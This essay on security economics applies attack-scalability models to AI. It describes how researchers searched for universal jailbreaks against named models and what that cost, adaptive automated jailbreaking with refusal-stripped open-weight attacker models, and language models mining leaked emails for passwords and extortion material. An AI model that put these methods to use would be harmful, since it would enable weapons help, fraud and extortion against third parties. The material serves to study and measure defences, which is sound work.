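# How attack scalability shapes which AI vulnerabilities matter most

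## Scalable attacks and the cost per victim

The scalability of an attack is how its total cost changes with the number of targets. Robbing ten houses takes a burglar roughly ten times the work of robbing one, but a fraudster with a working mailing system spends hardly more on ten million emails than on five million. Writers on the economics of computer security call an attack scalable if its total cost hardly rises with the number of targets. They therefore call mass email scalable and would call burglary non-scalable.

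The distinction is older than today's AI systems, but it matters a great deal for them because many products run on few models. A firm that offers a chatbot or a coding assistant usually adapts a large model that another firm trained. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a weakness in such a model can affect many applications and the people who use them. But the number of people an attacker actually harms through a shared weakness depends on what the attacker must spend before the first target, what each further target costs, and how often the attack works.

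### Four kinds of attack and their victims

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model into giving help its developer meant it to refuse. The attacker is the person who types the prompt, and the victims are third parties, such as people the attacker defrauds or injures with the model's help.

Prompt injection is text from a third party that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. For example, an attacker hides a command in a web page, and a model summarising the page for a user carries it out. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and notes that in many cases the user is the one harmed. The danger is greater with AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running code, browsing or sending messages, because a hijacked agent acts with whatever access its user gave it.

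Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model misbehaves. Developers collect much of that data from the public web, where outsiders can change it. If the misbehaviour appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, the attacker has planted a backdoor. The victims are the model's developer and the people who rely on its output.

A supply-chain attack tampers with a component that many people and organisations install and trust, such as a code library or a pretrained model. Its victims are those who install the tampered component, most of whom have never dealt with the attacker.

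These categories overlap. NIST classifies data poisoning under supply-chain attacks, but notes that a planted trigger can also work as a jailbreak, in which case the harm again falls on third parties. NIST also uses "prompt injection" for commands that users type themselves, and calls the hidden-text kind "indirect". Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking. On Willison's definition, which the blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an injection needs an application that joins trusted instructions to untrusted text, whereas a jailbreak targets the safety filters in the model itself. Willison's usage is more convenient for counting victims, because an injected command harms the person whose session it enters, while a jailbreaker's chat session harms nobody until the output leaves it.

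### Why targeted attackers need rich victims

Close to two billion people used the internet in 2010. Many neglected even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed in any one year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley (2010) looked to the attackers' costs for an explanation.

In Herley's model, an attacker goes after N users, succeeds with a share Y of them (the yield), and extracts an average value V from each success, so the reward is N × Y × V. Doubling N doubles the reward for any attacker. It also doubles the cost of a non-scalable attack, but the cost of a scalable attack less than doubles and often barely rises, so profit grows faster than the number of targets. "In that case, you attack everyone as often as possible," Herley told the workshop where he presented the paper, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted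 Attacks* (2010).

Herley estimated the gap from a documented spam campaign of 350 million emails that brought in $2,800, assuming that the spammer only broke even. An attacker who spends one hour per target, at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people for the same $2,800. The spammer's reach is about 900,000 times larger.

The targeted attacker can try to compensate for smaller reach with a better yield, more valuable victims, or both. The attacker matches the spammer's return for the same outlay only if the improvement in yield multiplied by the improvement in value per victim equals the ratio of the spammer's reach to the attacker's. A better yield is not enough by itself. In an experiment Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personally tailored ones fooled 72%, a 4.5-fold improvement. With that improvement, the attacker would still need victims worth about 200,000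 times as much as those in the spam example. These are rough figures from one campaign and one experiment, but even a hundredfold error would not close the gap.

Competition makes matters worse for anyone who attacks by hand. Mass attackers sell so many stolen passwords and hijacked computers that the price of each falls. Spammers can respond by sending more messages, but increasing volume doesn't help an attacker who has a fixed cost per target.

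The targeted attacker therefore has to find people worth far more than average. This is possible only if value is concentrated in a few people and visible from outside, so that the attacker can tell who they are. Wealth in the United States is concentrated enough, since by Herley's figure fewer than 2% of people have more than the average. But a targeted attacker will ignore the other 98%, because they lower the average take, so most users never see most attacks, even if their defences are poor.

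This argument assumes that tailoring an attack takes effort. Herley calculated that a spammer could afford to spend at most an extra $0.00002 per message on personalisation, which rules out human labour. Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026) remark in *Attack Once, Compromise All?* that this part of the argument may no longer hold now that AI can do the personalising.

### Why many possible attacks never happen

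Mass attacks reach everybody at little cost per victim, but they do not exploit every careless habit, as *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) observed. In one survey, a fifth of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet estimates of the share of users who lost control of an account in a year were below 5%.

Their answer is that a mass attack has to pay in expectation. The attacker does not know in advance which users are weak and finds out only by attacking them, so the successes must cover the cost of all the failures. In slightly simplified form:

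expected gain = (1 − s) × (sum of pᵢ × Gᵢ over all N users) − C(N)

Here pᵢ is the chance that user i succumbs, Gᵢ is what the attacker then gains, s is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud anyway, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N users. A user may be a very easy target and still come to no harm, because the attacker's expected gain from all N users is too small to cover C(N).

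Florêncio and Herley give the example of an attack that guesses banking passwords from dogs' names. Suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name as their password, that a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. If the three are independent, the attack opens one account in every million. If a hundred attackers try it, they all get into the same account, and each can expect a hundredth of its contents. If the account holds $100, each attacker can expect a ten-thousandth of a cent per user attacked, and still has to search for the dogs' names of a million users. The percentages are illustrative, but the probabilities multiply in the same way for any attack that depends on several independent conditions.

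As a result, everyone else's care protects careless users. A weak password habit matters little if few people share it, and a whole population can be careless and still be safe if its members are careless in different ways. Users of a single AI model lack this protection when the weakness is in the model itself, because they all share it.

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) gives a threshold for when attacking everyone is profitable. If an attempt costs C and a success brings a net gain of G, the share of viable targets must exceed C/(G + C). If 1% of people are viable, a success must net more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. A target is viable only if the attacker ends up with money, which is much harder than gaining access. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) explains that banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a million stolen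 passwords still needs accomplices to turn the balances into cash, and each accomplice can handle only one or two transfers. The same article argues that most types of attack are not scalable, because they include at least one step that needs a person's attention for each target.

These models describe attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attacks motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as advanced persistent threats, the long and well-resourced intrusions usually associated with states. This is a serious omission for AI systems. Someone who jailbreaks a model to hurt people does not need to make a profit, so a low expected gain will not deter them. They do have a budget, though, and the cost per victim determines how many people they can hurt with it.

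### The cost per victim

Let the attacker spend a fixed cost F before hitting the first target, for instance on finding a flaw or building a tool, and a marginal cost m on each target. With n targets the bill comes to F + mn. If the attack works on a share p of the targets, it succeeds np times. Dividing the one by the other gives

cost per victim = (F + mn) / (np) = F/(np) + m/p

The term F/(np) shrinks as the number of targets grows, because the same preparation is spread over more successes. The term m/p does not depend on n, so attacking more targets cannot bring the cost per victim below m/p.

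A hypothetical mass attack costs $10,000 to prepare and nothing per target, and it works on one target in a thousand (F = $10,000, m = 0, p = 0.1%). If the attacker sends it to a million people, it succeeds 1,000 times, at $10 per victim. A hypothetical tailored attack needs no preparation, costs $200 of work per target and works half the time (F = 0, m = $200, p = 50%). It costs $400 per victim, regardless of how many people the attacker targets.

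| Targets | Successes of the mass attack | Cost per victim, mass attack | Cost per victim, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | $10,000 | $400 |
| 25,000 | 25 | $400 | $400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $10 | $400 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | $0.10 | $400 |

The tailored attack is cheaper below 25,000 targets, but above that the mass attack is cheaper by a growing margin, even though its success rate is 500 times lower. An evaluation that reported only success rates would rank the tailored attack as the greater threat, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about large numbers of victims.

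By the same formula, a defender might make mass attacks much more expensive by adding a small cost per target. Because the mass attack fails 999 times in 1,000, the attacker pays any marginal cost a thousand times for each success. A charge of one cent per target would add $10 to the cost per victim, doubling it. Herley mentions a proposal to charge a small fee on every email. He also mentions address space layout randomisation, which arranges each computer's memory differently so that an attack that works on one machine needs fresh work on the next. Both turn a scalable attack into a non-scalable one without repairing the underlying flaw.

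Fixed costs also affect how attackers behave. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue that developing a new attack is expensive enough that mass attackers put it off and keep using the ones they have. Their model predicts that these attackers will mostly exploit one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer simple vulnerabilities and be slow to adopt new ones. Data from two million recorded attack signatures supported these predictions. An attacker who has paid the fixed cost F has good reason to spread it over more targets before paying it again.

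The symbol p is best read as the share of targets on which the attack works, rather than the chance that each attempt succeeds. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that today's mass attacks on a given target typically all fail or all succeed, since every attempt is the same. The success rate of 0.1% therefore means that one target in a thousand has the flaw, and repeating the attack ten times on the other 999 achieves nothing. If every target runs the same software or the same model, p can be close to 1 until the owner repairs the flaw and close to 0 afterwards.

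Lohn asks what would change if AI made every attempt different, so that repeated attempts raised the chance of a breach. In Lohn's model, relatively few extra layers of defence make up for enormous numbers of attempts. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time hold the chance of a breach by five attackers to one in a thousand. By the same equation, 27 such layers would do the same against five million attackers. The result depends on the layers failing independently, which is hard to achieve with defences built around one model.

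How well an attack scales depends partly on the design of the system under attack. Hetzel and colleagues, who study electronic voting and other cryptographic protocols, suppose that an adversary can break any single secret and count how many people each break affects. If everyone trusts one central authority to vouch for identities, stealing that authority's key affects them all. The damage is smaller when users vouch for each other. In one large network of this kind, the best-connected key directly affected 965 of 39,796 participants, or about 2.4%.

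### Exposed, compromised, harmed

The formula counts a victim wherever the attack succeeds, even though a successful attack may hurt nobody. Reach is the number of people, organisations or agents that one working attack affects, so any figure for it has to specify whether they were exposed, compromised or harmed. The exposed are those the attack could have hit. The compromised are those on whom it worked, meaning that the malicious code ran or the model followed the planted instruction. The harmed are those who lost something as a result.

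The reported scale of an attack can be very different from the number of people it reaches. On 8 September 2025 an attacker tricked a well-known developer on npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download reusable code, and gained access to their account. The attacker then published malicious versions of several very popular packages. SiliconANGLE's *Massive npm hack poisons 18 packages with billions of downloads* (2025) reported that the 18 packages had more than 2.6 billion downloads a week. But the malicious versions were up for only about two hours before their removal began. If downloads were spread evenly over the week, there would be about 31 million in two hours. The number of downloads also differs from the number of people, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

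Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack*, an analysis by a cloud-security company, found the affected packages in about 99% of the computing environments it could observe and the malware itself in about 10%. The first figure measures exposure and the second is closer to a measure of compromise, though malicious code can sit in a system without ever running. The malware targeted cryptocurrency wallets. In *all to steal a couple dollars*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, TheJH (2025) quotes a same-day count by the Security Alliance, according to which the attacker appeared to have stolen about five cents' worth of one cryptocurrency and about $20 more. That count was early and covers only theft, not the hours companies spent finding and removing the packages.

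Anyone who wanted to call this the largest attack of its kind could do so truthfully, and so could anyone who wanted to call it a $20 theft. The harm itself is a product:

expected harm = number harmed × average harm per victim

Reach, at its last stage, is the number of people harmed, and severity is the average harm per victim. Total harm is the product of the two, so an attack that costs 1,000 people $50 each does as much damage as one that costs a single person $50,000. Doubling either factor doubles the harm, so there is no need to decide which matters more in general. Measuring only one can still make sense for a particular purpose. Severity scores for software flaws, such as CVSS, focus on a single system. Hetzel and colleagues deliberately count only how many inputs an attack affects, reasoning that whether exposing a vote is worse than altering one depends on the election.

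Both factors are hard to measure after the fact, but harm per victim is harder because a few people usually bear most of the losses. Florêncio and Herley show in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys* that in a survey of 1,000 people, a single unverified report of a $50,000 loss is enough to produce a national loss estimate of $10 billion.

Each of the cases below therefore ends with the same five figures: the fixed cost, the marginal cost, the number exposed, the number known to be harmed, and the time until repair. The time until repair is included because it limits how many targets a scalable attack can reach. In several cases, one or more of these figures have not been published and are listed as "unknown". An attack with no known victims may still have harmed people who never found out.

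## Universal jailbreaks: what it costs to find one

A jailbreak that works once yields one forbidden answer, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon or a break-in usually needs many answers, and so needs a jailbreak that keeps working across requests. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team tests safeguards for several leading developers, compares it to a recipe. The effort of finding one is the same however many requests it is then used for.

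In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, estimated this cost in dollars for four leading models.

### FAR.AI's test

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used the companies' paid interfaces for programmers, so the attacks had to get past each model's own training and any filters the company runs around it.

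The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 candidates at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) assembled another 500 by hand.

The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Running every candidate on every request was impractical, so the team tested them in three stages. A candidate first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The team tested the remaining candidates on all 72 and called a candidate universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

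| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average spend per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | no finds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | no finds |

The expert's candidates were universal far more often than the random ones, at 77% versus 6.3% against Grok 4.5 and 46% versus 1.8% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert failed to jailbreak the other two models. For the most part, the expert exploited weaknesses that the random search had already found, but did so more effectively.

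The counts are probably too low. Automated graders decided whether each answer was specific, relevant and harmful enough to count as a success. When the team checked 600 answers by hand, it found that the graders had passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests could score below 75% and drop out of the count.

A "universal" jailbreak also may not work in every domain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement of the results, describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every domain. But the full results include no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, even with expert guidance, and most of the random finds worked in only one domain.

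The July test did not cover some models now on the market that rival or succeed those of the four companies. The most comparable figures for newer models come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. It puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against the most robust of 24 models to 11.4% against the least. We cannot convert these rates into FAR.AI's prices, because a successful attempt may yield only one answer and nothing reusable. But they suggest that the gap between well-defended and poorly defended models persists among newer models.

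### How the dollar estimate works

The $58 is the amount the team spent on the random search against Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found, so the search must have cost about $3,650. The first stage alone took 40,000 attempts (1,000 candidates on 8 requests in each of five domains), so an average attempt cost at most about 9 cents.

An average over 63 finds is not quite what an attacker would pay, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Nor does the average take account of how similar the finds are to each other. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which multiplies four quantities:

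expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The price per attempt follows from the length of the prompts and answers and from what the company charges for them.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests. A careful attacker first screens each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Candidates that pass are tested on 95 more requests, for a total of 103. That is enough to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. If a share s of candidates passes the screening, the average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + 95s. If one in ten passes, the average is 17.5, compared with 103 if every candidate gets the full test.

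How many candidates an attacker must try depends on how common working jailbreaks are. If 20 candidates in 1,000 would pass both tests, the attacker can expect to try 50 to find one.

The last factor raises the cost when the successful candidates are similar, because ten variants of one trick are closer to one weakness than to ten. The team measured how many building blocks the candidates shared and discounted them for the overlap.

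Suppose an attempt costs 9 cents, one candidate in ten survives the screening, one in fifty is universal, and the correction for near-duplicates is a factor of 2. The expected cost is then $0.09 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or about $158. An attacker who skipped the screening would pay about $927. All of these inputs except the 9 cents are invented, but the results are close to the real estimates. For Grok 4.5, the team estimated $102 to $206 with screening and $719 to $954 without, depending on the domain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it estimated $307 to $581 with screening. These ranges exclude biology, where the team found no universal jailbreak for either model and so had no basis for an estimate.

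The two methods rank the same models as weakest, but not the same domains. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by average spend, at $24 per find, but the most expensive of the four domains with finds by the second method, at $206. The second method penalises near-duplicates and jailbreaks that only just clear the 75% bar, and many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-duplicates or may have only just cleared it. The figure for a single domain is therefore accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

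If no candidate worked against a model, the team could not calculate the number of candidates tried per success, because that would mean dividing by zero. They instead used a standard statistical rule. If something has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. A thousand failed candidates therefore suggest that fewer than about three in a thousand would work, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 or so. Converted into dollars, this lower bound is "more than $14,200" for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

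That figure is a lower bound, and it reflects the size of the search as much as the strength of the model. A search of the same model that was ten times as large and still found nothing would raise the bound about tenfold. Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same bound in biology. The real cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, or there may be no universal jailbreak of this type.

FAR.AI's headline figures, $58 and more than $14,000, are an average from the first method and a lower bound from the second. The gap is still very large using the second method alone, where the bound is roughly 70 to 140 times the estimates for Grok 4.5.

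### What the price leaves out

The price is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. It covers the cost of running the candidates, but not the red-teamer's time or the work of collecting 67 building blocks, writing the software that combines them and preparing hundreds of test requests. FAR.AI says in the announcement that the figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and are not a market price.

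Labour could easily cost more than the computing. According to Davies, the time that expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours as safeguards improved, although the team eventually broke every system it tested. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, 7 hours comes to $700, or twelve times the $58. But an attacker need not repeat all of FAR.AI's work, because some of the building blocks were public, and FAR.AI estimated that a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

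The team also did not check whether the answers were correct. The graders looked for specific and usable detail, so a confident answer with a wrong quantity would have passed. Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which more capable models lost little of their ability when jailbroken, so this omission may matter less than it once did.

For the two robust models, the test's most important omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker reads the model's response and adjusts the next attempt. FAR.AI fixed every candidate in its pool in advance and left out adaptive attacks because each requires its own search against the live model, which was too expensive to repeat across so many candidates and requests. Cisco, which sells security products, compared 15 models in *Proprietary Problems*, and its results give an idea of the difference adaptation can make. Against GPT-5.4, single messages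 succeeded 2.74% of the time, and attacks that continued over several turns succeeded 24.68% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16%. Three Amazon models, however, did better against the longer attacks.

### What adaptive attacks add

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested adaptive attacks against Claude Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8, and later added the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used HackAgent, an open-source tool in which one language model attacks another. The attacker was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with its refusals removed. It worked through 7,826 harmful requests, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed that the answer was harmful.

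| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search over many rewordings | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The last row is consistent with FAR.AI's result. Fixed disguises hardly ever worked in nearly 47,000 attempts against each of the two models. Adaptive search worked far more often, usually on the first or second rewording.

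FAR.AI also tested Opus 4.8 in an earlier round and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, meaning no single recipe that worked on three-quarters of the domain's requests. Franco's adaptive search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests to the same model. The two results are compatible because HackAgent started a new search for every request, so its successes need not have anything in common.

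With a universal jailbreak, nearly all the cost is fixed, and the next request costs only a few cents. HackAgent's software is free, so the fixed cost is small, but the attacker pays for a new search for each request, and most searches fail. The searches use computing time instead of labour, so the marginal cost is much lower than for an attack by hand, though not negligible. Franco gives no price per success, but abandoned one set of adaptive attacks on Fable 5.1 because it cost too much.

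In FAR.AI's test, a low-effort search found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5. An attacker could also look for one with adaptive search, so this result does not show that none exists.

Two features of Franco's study limit the comparison with FAR.AI's prices. The requests extend beyond weapons and hacking to topics such as copyright and medical advice, where answering a request that should be refused usually does less harm. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so some of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness may be due to the stronger attacker. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible, but not its size.

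### How far one jailbreak spreads

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it for one request after another, since by definition it works on most of them, and can also share it. Copying the text is free, and recipients need neither the toolkit nor the skill that went into finding it. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the industry's Frontier Model Forum has proposed a severity scale whose criteria include a jailbreak's breadth and ease of use.

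Attackers can also choose among models. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so the security of all of them depends heavily on the weakest one within reach. The attacker only has to pay for the cheapest jailbreak among the models capable enough for the task. If both Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 would do, that is the $58 jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and the price would stay the same even if Anthropic made Fable 5 a hundred times harder to break.

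The condition about capability matters because, if only the best-defended model can help with a task, its safeguards protect everyone, however weak the other models' safeguards are. How often this is so depends on how far the other models lag behind in capability. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), the August bulletin from F5, a company that sells security products, reported that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones in capability while the gap in security stayed the same. F5 ranked Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest, in line with FAR.AI's ranking.

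### Central repairs and downloaded models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for all users at once, so when it blocks a jailbreak, that jailbreak stops working for everyone who has it. The protection may be separate from the model. When Timm and colleagues sent their harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 without any jailbreak, Anthropic's system rejected all of them before the model had produced a word. Anthropic can update this kind of filter without retraining anything.

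Such repairs can be quick. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how biosecurity testers found that an early version of the model, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading safety screening. They reported this on 30 October 2026, OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the corrected model refused every such request. This was a general weakness rather than a jailbreak, and OpenAI fixed it before release, when no users depended on the model. The case is best taken as evidence of how fast a company can act once told about a problem.

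Companies can also watch for misuse and ban accounts. GovAI's review *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists monitoring and access control as the two main safeguards that developers apply once a model is in use. Like the small charge per email that Herley discussed, bans raise the attacker's marginal cost, even though the jailbreak still works. If the company bans the user after every fiftieth harmful request, the attacker needs a new account for each fifty. In an extreme case, a company can withdraw access to a model altogether. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities.

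How long a shared jailbreak lasts in practice is unclear. Published measurements that follow a single jailbreak from its release until it stops working are hard to find, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Timm and colleagues did not copy public jailbreaks word for word because they expected companies to have blocked the exact texts, but they found that the underlying ideas often still worked in a new form. Blocking one text may therefore force an attacker to rewrite the jailbreak, but not to search for a new one.

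Some companies do not block even the exact text of a public jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A new version of a model can be more or less vulnerable to jailbreaks than the last, so an attacker may benefit from waiting for the next release. With expert guidance, FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains it found about as many for Grok 4.5 or more. Fable 5.1 did worse overall than Fable 5 in Franco's tests but improved on child safety.

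Developers can't apply any of these repairs to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A developer can publish a safer version, but it can't delete the old one from other people's computers, see what they do with it or ban them. A jailbreak for the old version therefore works for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Filters don't help either, because whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety ranking, tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without any safety filters.

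Both main studies in this section relied on this fact. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft its harmful requests and to write the sample answers it used to grade the other models. Franco attacked Anthropic's models with open-weight models that no longer refused anything. Finding a jailbreak takes almost no effort or money for the kinds of help such models can already give, and safeguards on closed models protect only against what the open ones cannot yet do.

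### From cost per use to cost per victim

The jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58 to find. If the attacker and others use it for 1,000 requests, the search costs 5.8 cents per request.

Each request also costs up to about 9 cents to send, and a jailbreak that barely counts as universal fails a quarter of the time. With F = $58, m = $0.09 and p = 75%, the formula from the previous section gives a cost per successful answer of about $77 if the jailbreak is used once and about 20 cents if it is used 1,000 times. At 1,000 uses, the attacker has already spent more on sending requests than on finding the jailbreak, and further sharing hardly lowers the cost per answer.

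Neither $77 nor 20 cents is a cost per victim, because an answer doesn't injure anyone by itself. All 1,000 requests might come from one person working on an attack that fails, or from a thousand people who are each curious enough to send one. A single answer might also supply the missing step in an attack that kills hundreds.

The cost per victim, unlike the cost per answer, includes everything else the attacker must do. An attack that needs $20,000 of materials and labor and injures ten people would cost about $2,006 per victim with the $58 jailbreak. A free jailbreak would save the attacker less than $6 per victim, while a $14,200 jailbreak would raise the cost to $3,420 per victim, or 70% more. The price of a jailbreak therefore matters most when it is high compared with the rest of the attack, or when the attacker has little money to begin with. For a criminal who uses a model to extort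 people one at a time, much of the other cost recurs with every victim.

This calculation treats the model's help as one expense among others. If the attacker could not have carried out the attack without that help, all ten injuries depend on the jailbreak, and its price is a poor measure of its importance.

| Figure | Universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test |
|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro; for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, more than $14,200 if one exists; toolkit and labour not included |
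| Marginal cost | At most about 9 cents per request for Grok 4.5 and 13 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Number exposed | Unknown |
| Number known to be harmed | None, since this was a test |
| Time until repair | Unknown for models on company servers; no repair possible for copies already downloaded |

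## Extortion tailored to each victim by a language model

Herley's targeted attackers needed rich victims because people had to tailor each attack by hand. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models can now do much of this tailoring.

They say attackers used to choose between depth (much effort on one valuable target, such as a bank) and breadth (one generic attack on millions of people). Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them, is usually a broad attack. It treats every computer alike because nearly everyone wants their files back. Many owners would pay more to keep something on the computer secret, but the attacker would have to read the files to find it.

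### A simple model of what an attack is worth

Carlini and colleagues value an attack as follows:

value = (profit per exploit × number impacted) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The last term is a fixed cost. There is no separate term for marginal cost, so whatever the attacker spends on each victim has to be subtracted from the profit per exploit.

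Language models can make attacks on programs with few users more worthwhile by lowering the fixed cost of developing an exploit. Attackers have mostly ignored these programs because an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Researchers spent $270 having Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. They judged $90 per serious flaw, plus the cost of checking, too expensive for so few potential victims.

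The model could not yet write and test working exploits for these flaws. By January 2026, agents could do so for a harder target. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes how agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote more than 40 exploits for a flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter. Most challenges took less than an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The interpreters in popular browsers are at least ten times as complex, so exploits for them could cost much more.

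Models can also raise the profit per exploit, by reading each victim's files and choosing the threat most likely to make that person pay.

### What the models found in Enron's emails

Carlini and colleagues tested this on about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched the emails for passwords, comparing language models with a conventional tool companies use to detect leaks of sensitive data. Then they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails together and asked it to describe everyone the employee wrote to.

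| Search | Cost for all 150 mailboxes | Cost per mailbox | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional tool | $1.50 | 1 cent | Just over 300 passwords, precision just under 70% |
| Cheapest language models | $60 to $100 | 40 to 67 cents | Over 600 passwords, precision above 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reading whole mailboxes | Several thousand dollars | $20 or more | An extramarital affair |

Precision, the share of hits that are passwords, was about 70% for the conventional tool and more than 95% for the language models. Recall, the share of all passwords that a search finds, was about twice as high for the models. The team estimates that the models' extra cost pays off if a stolen password is worth more than 40 cents.

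The models also worked better in other languages. When the team translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found 21 passwords in each, less than a tenth of its English total. The language model's total varied by at most 6% between languages. An attacker who uses a model therefore does not have to build a new tool for each country.

Claude inferred from an employee's emails that he was having an affair. He discussed groceries and errands with one woman, which suggested she was his wife, and he flirted and met in secret with another, which suggested she was his lover. No single email stated the affair, so no conventional tool could have found it.

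The emails are more than twenty years old, and people send fewer passwords by email today, so the team warns against drawing strong conclusions from the totals. The archive has also been public for most of that time, so the models' training data may have included parts of it.

### The same search at 2026 prices

Reading a mailbox has probably become cheaper since then. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 over three years. At that pace, it would have fallen by a factor of 3 to 30 in the year and a half to December 2026. A search that cost $20 per mailbox would now cost between about $0.70 and $7.

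Heelan's bill gives a similar result. Heelan paid about $30 for 30 million tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge. If an Enron email averages 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the archive has 500 million. At Heelan's rate, reading it once would cost $500, or $3.33 per mailbox. The true figure could be several times higher, because agents reread the same text many times and companies usually charge less for that, so Heelan's average rate may be lower than the price of new text.

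Five dollars per mailbox is therefore a reasonable working estimate. An average Enron mailbox holds about 3,300 emails. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than nine hours, which would cost about $67 at the minimum wage Herley used.

### Which victims become worth attacking

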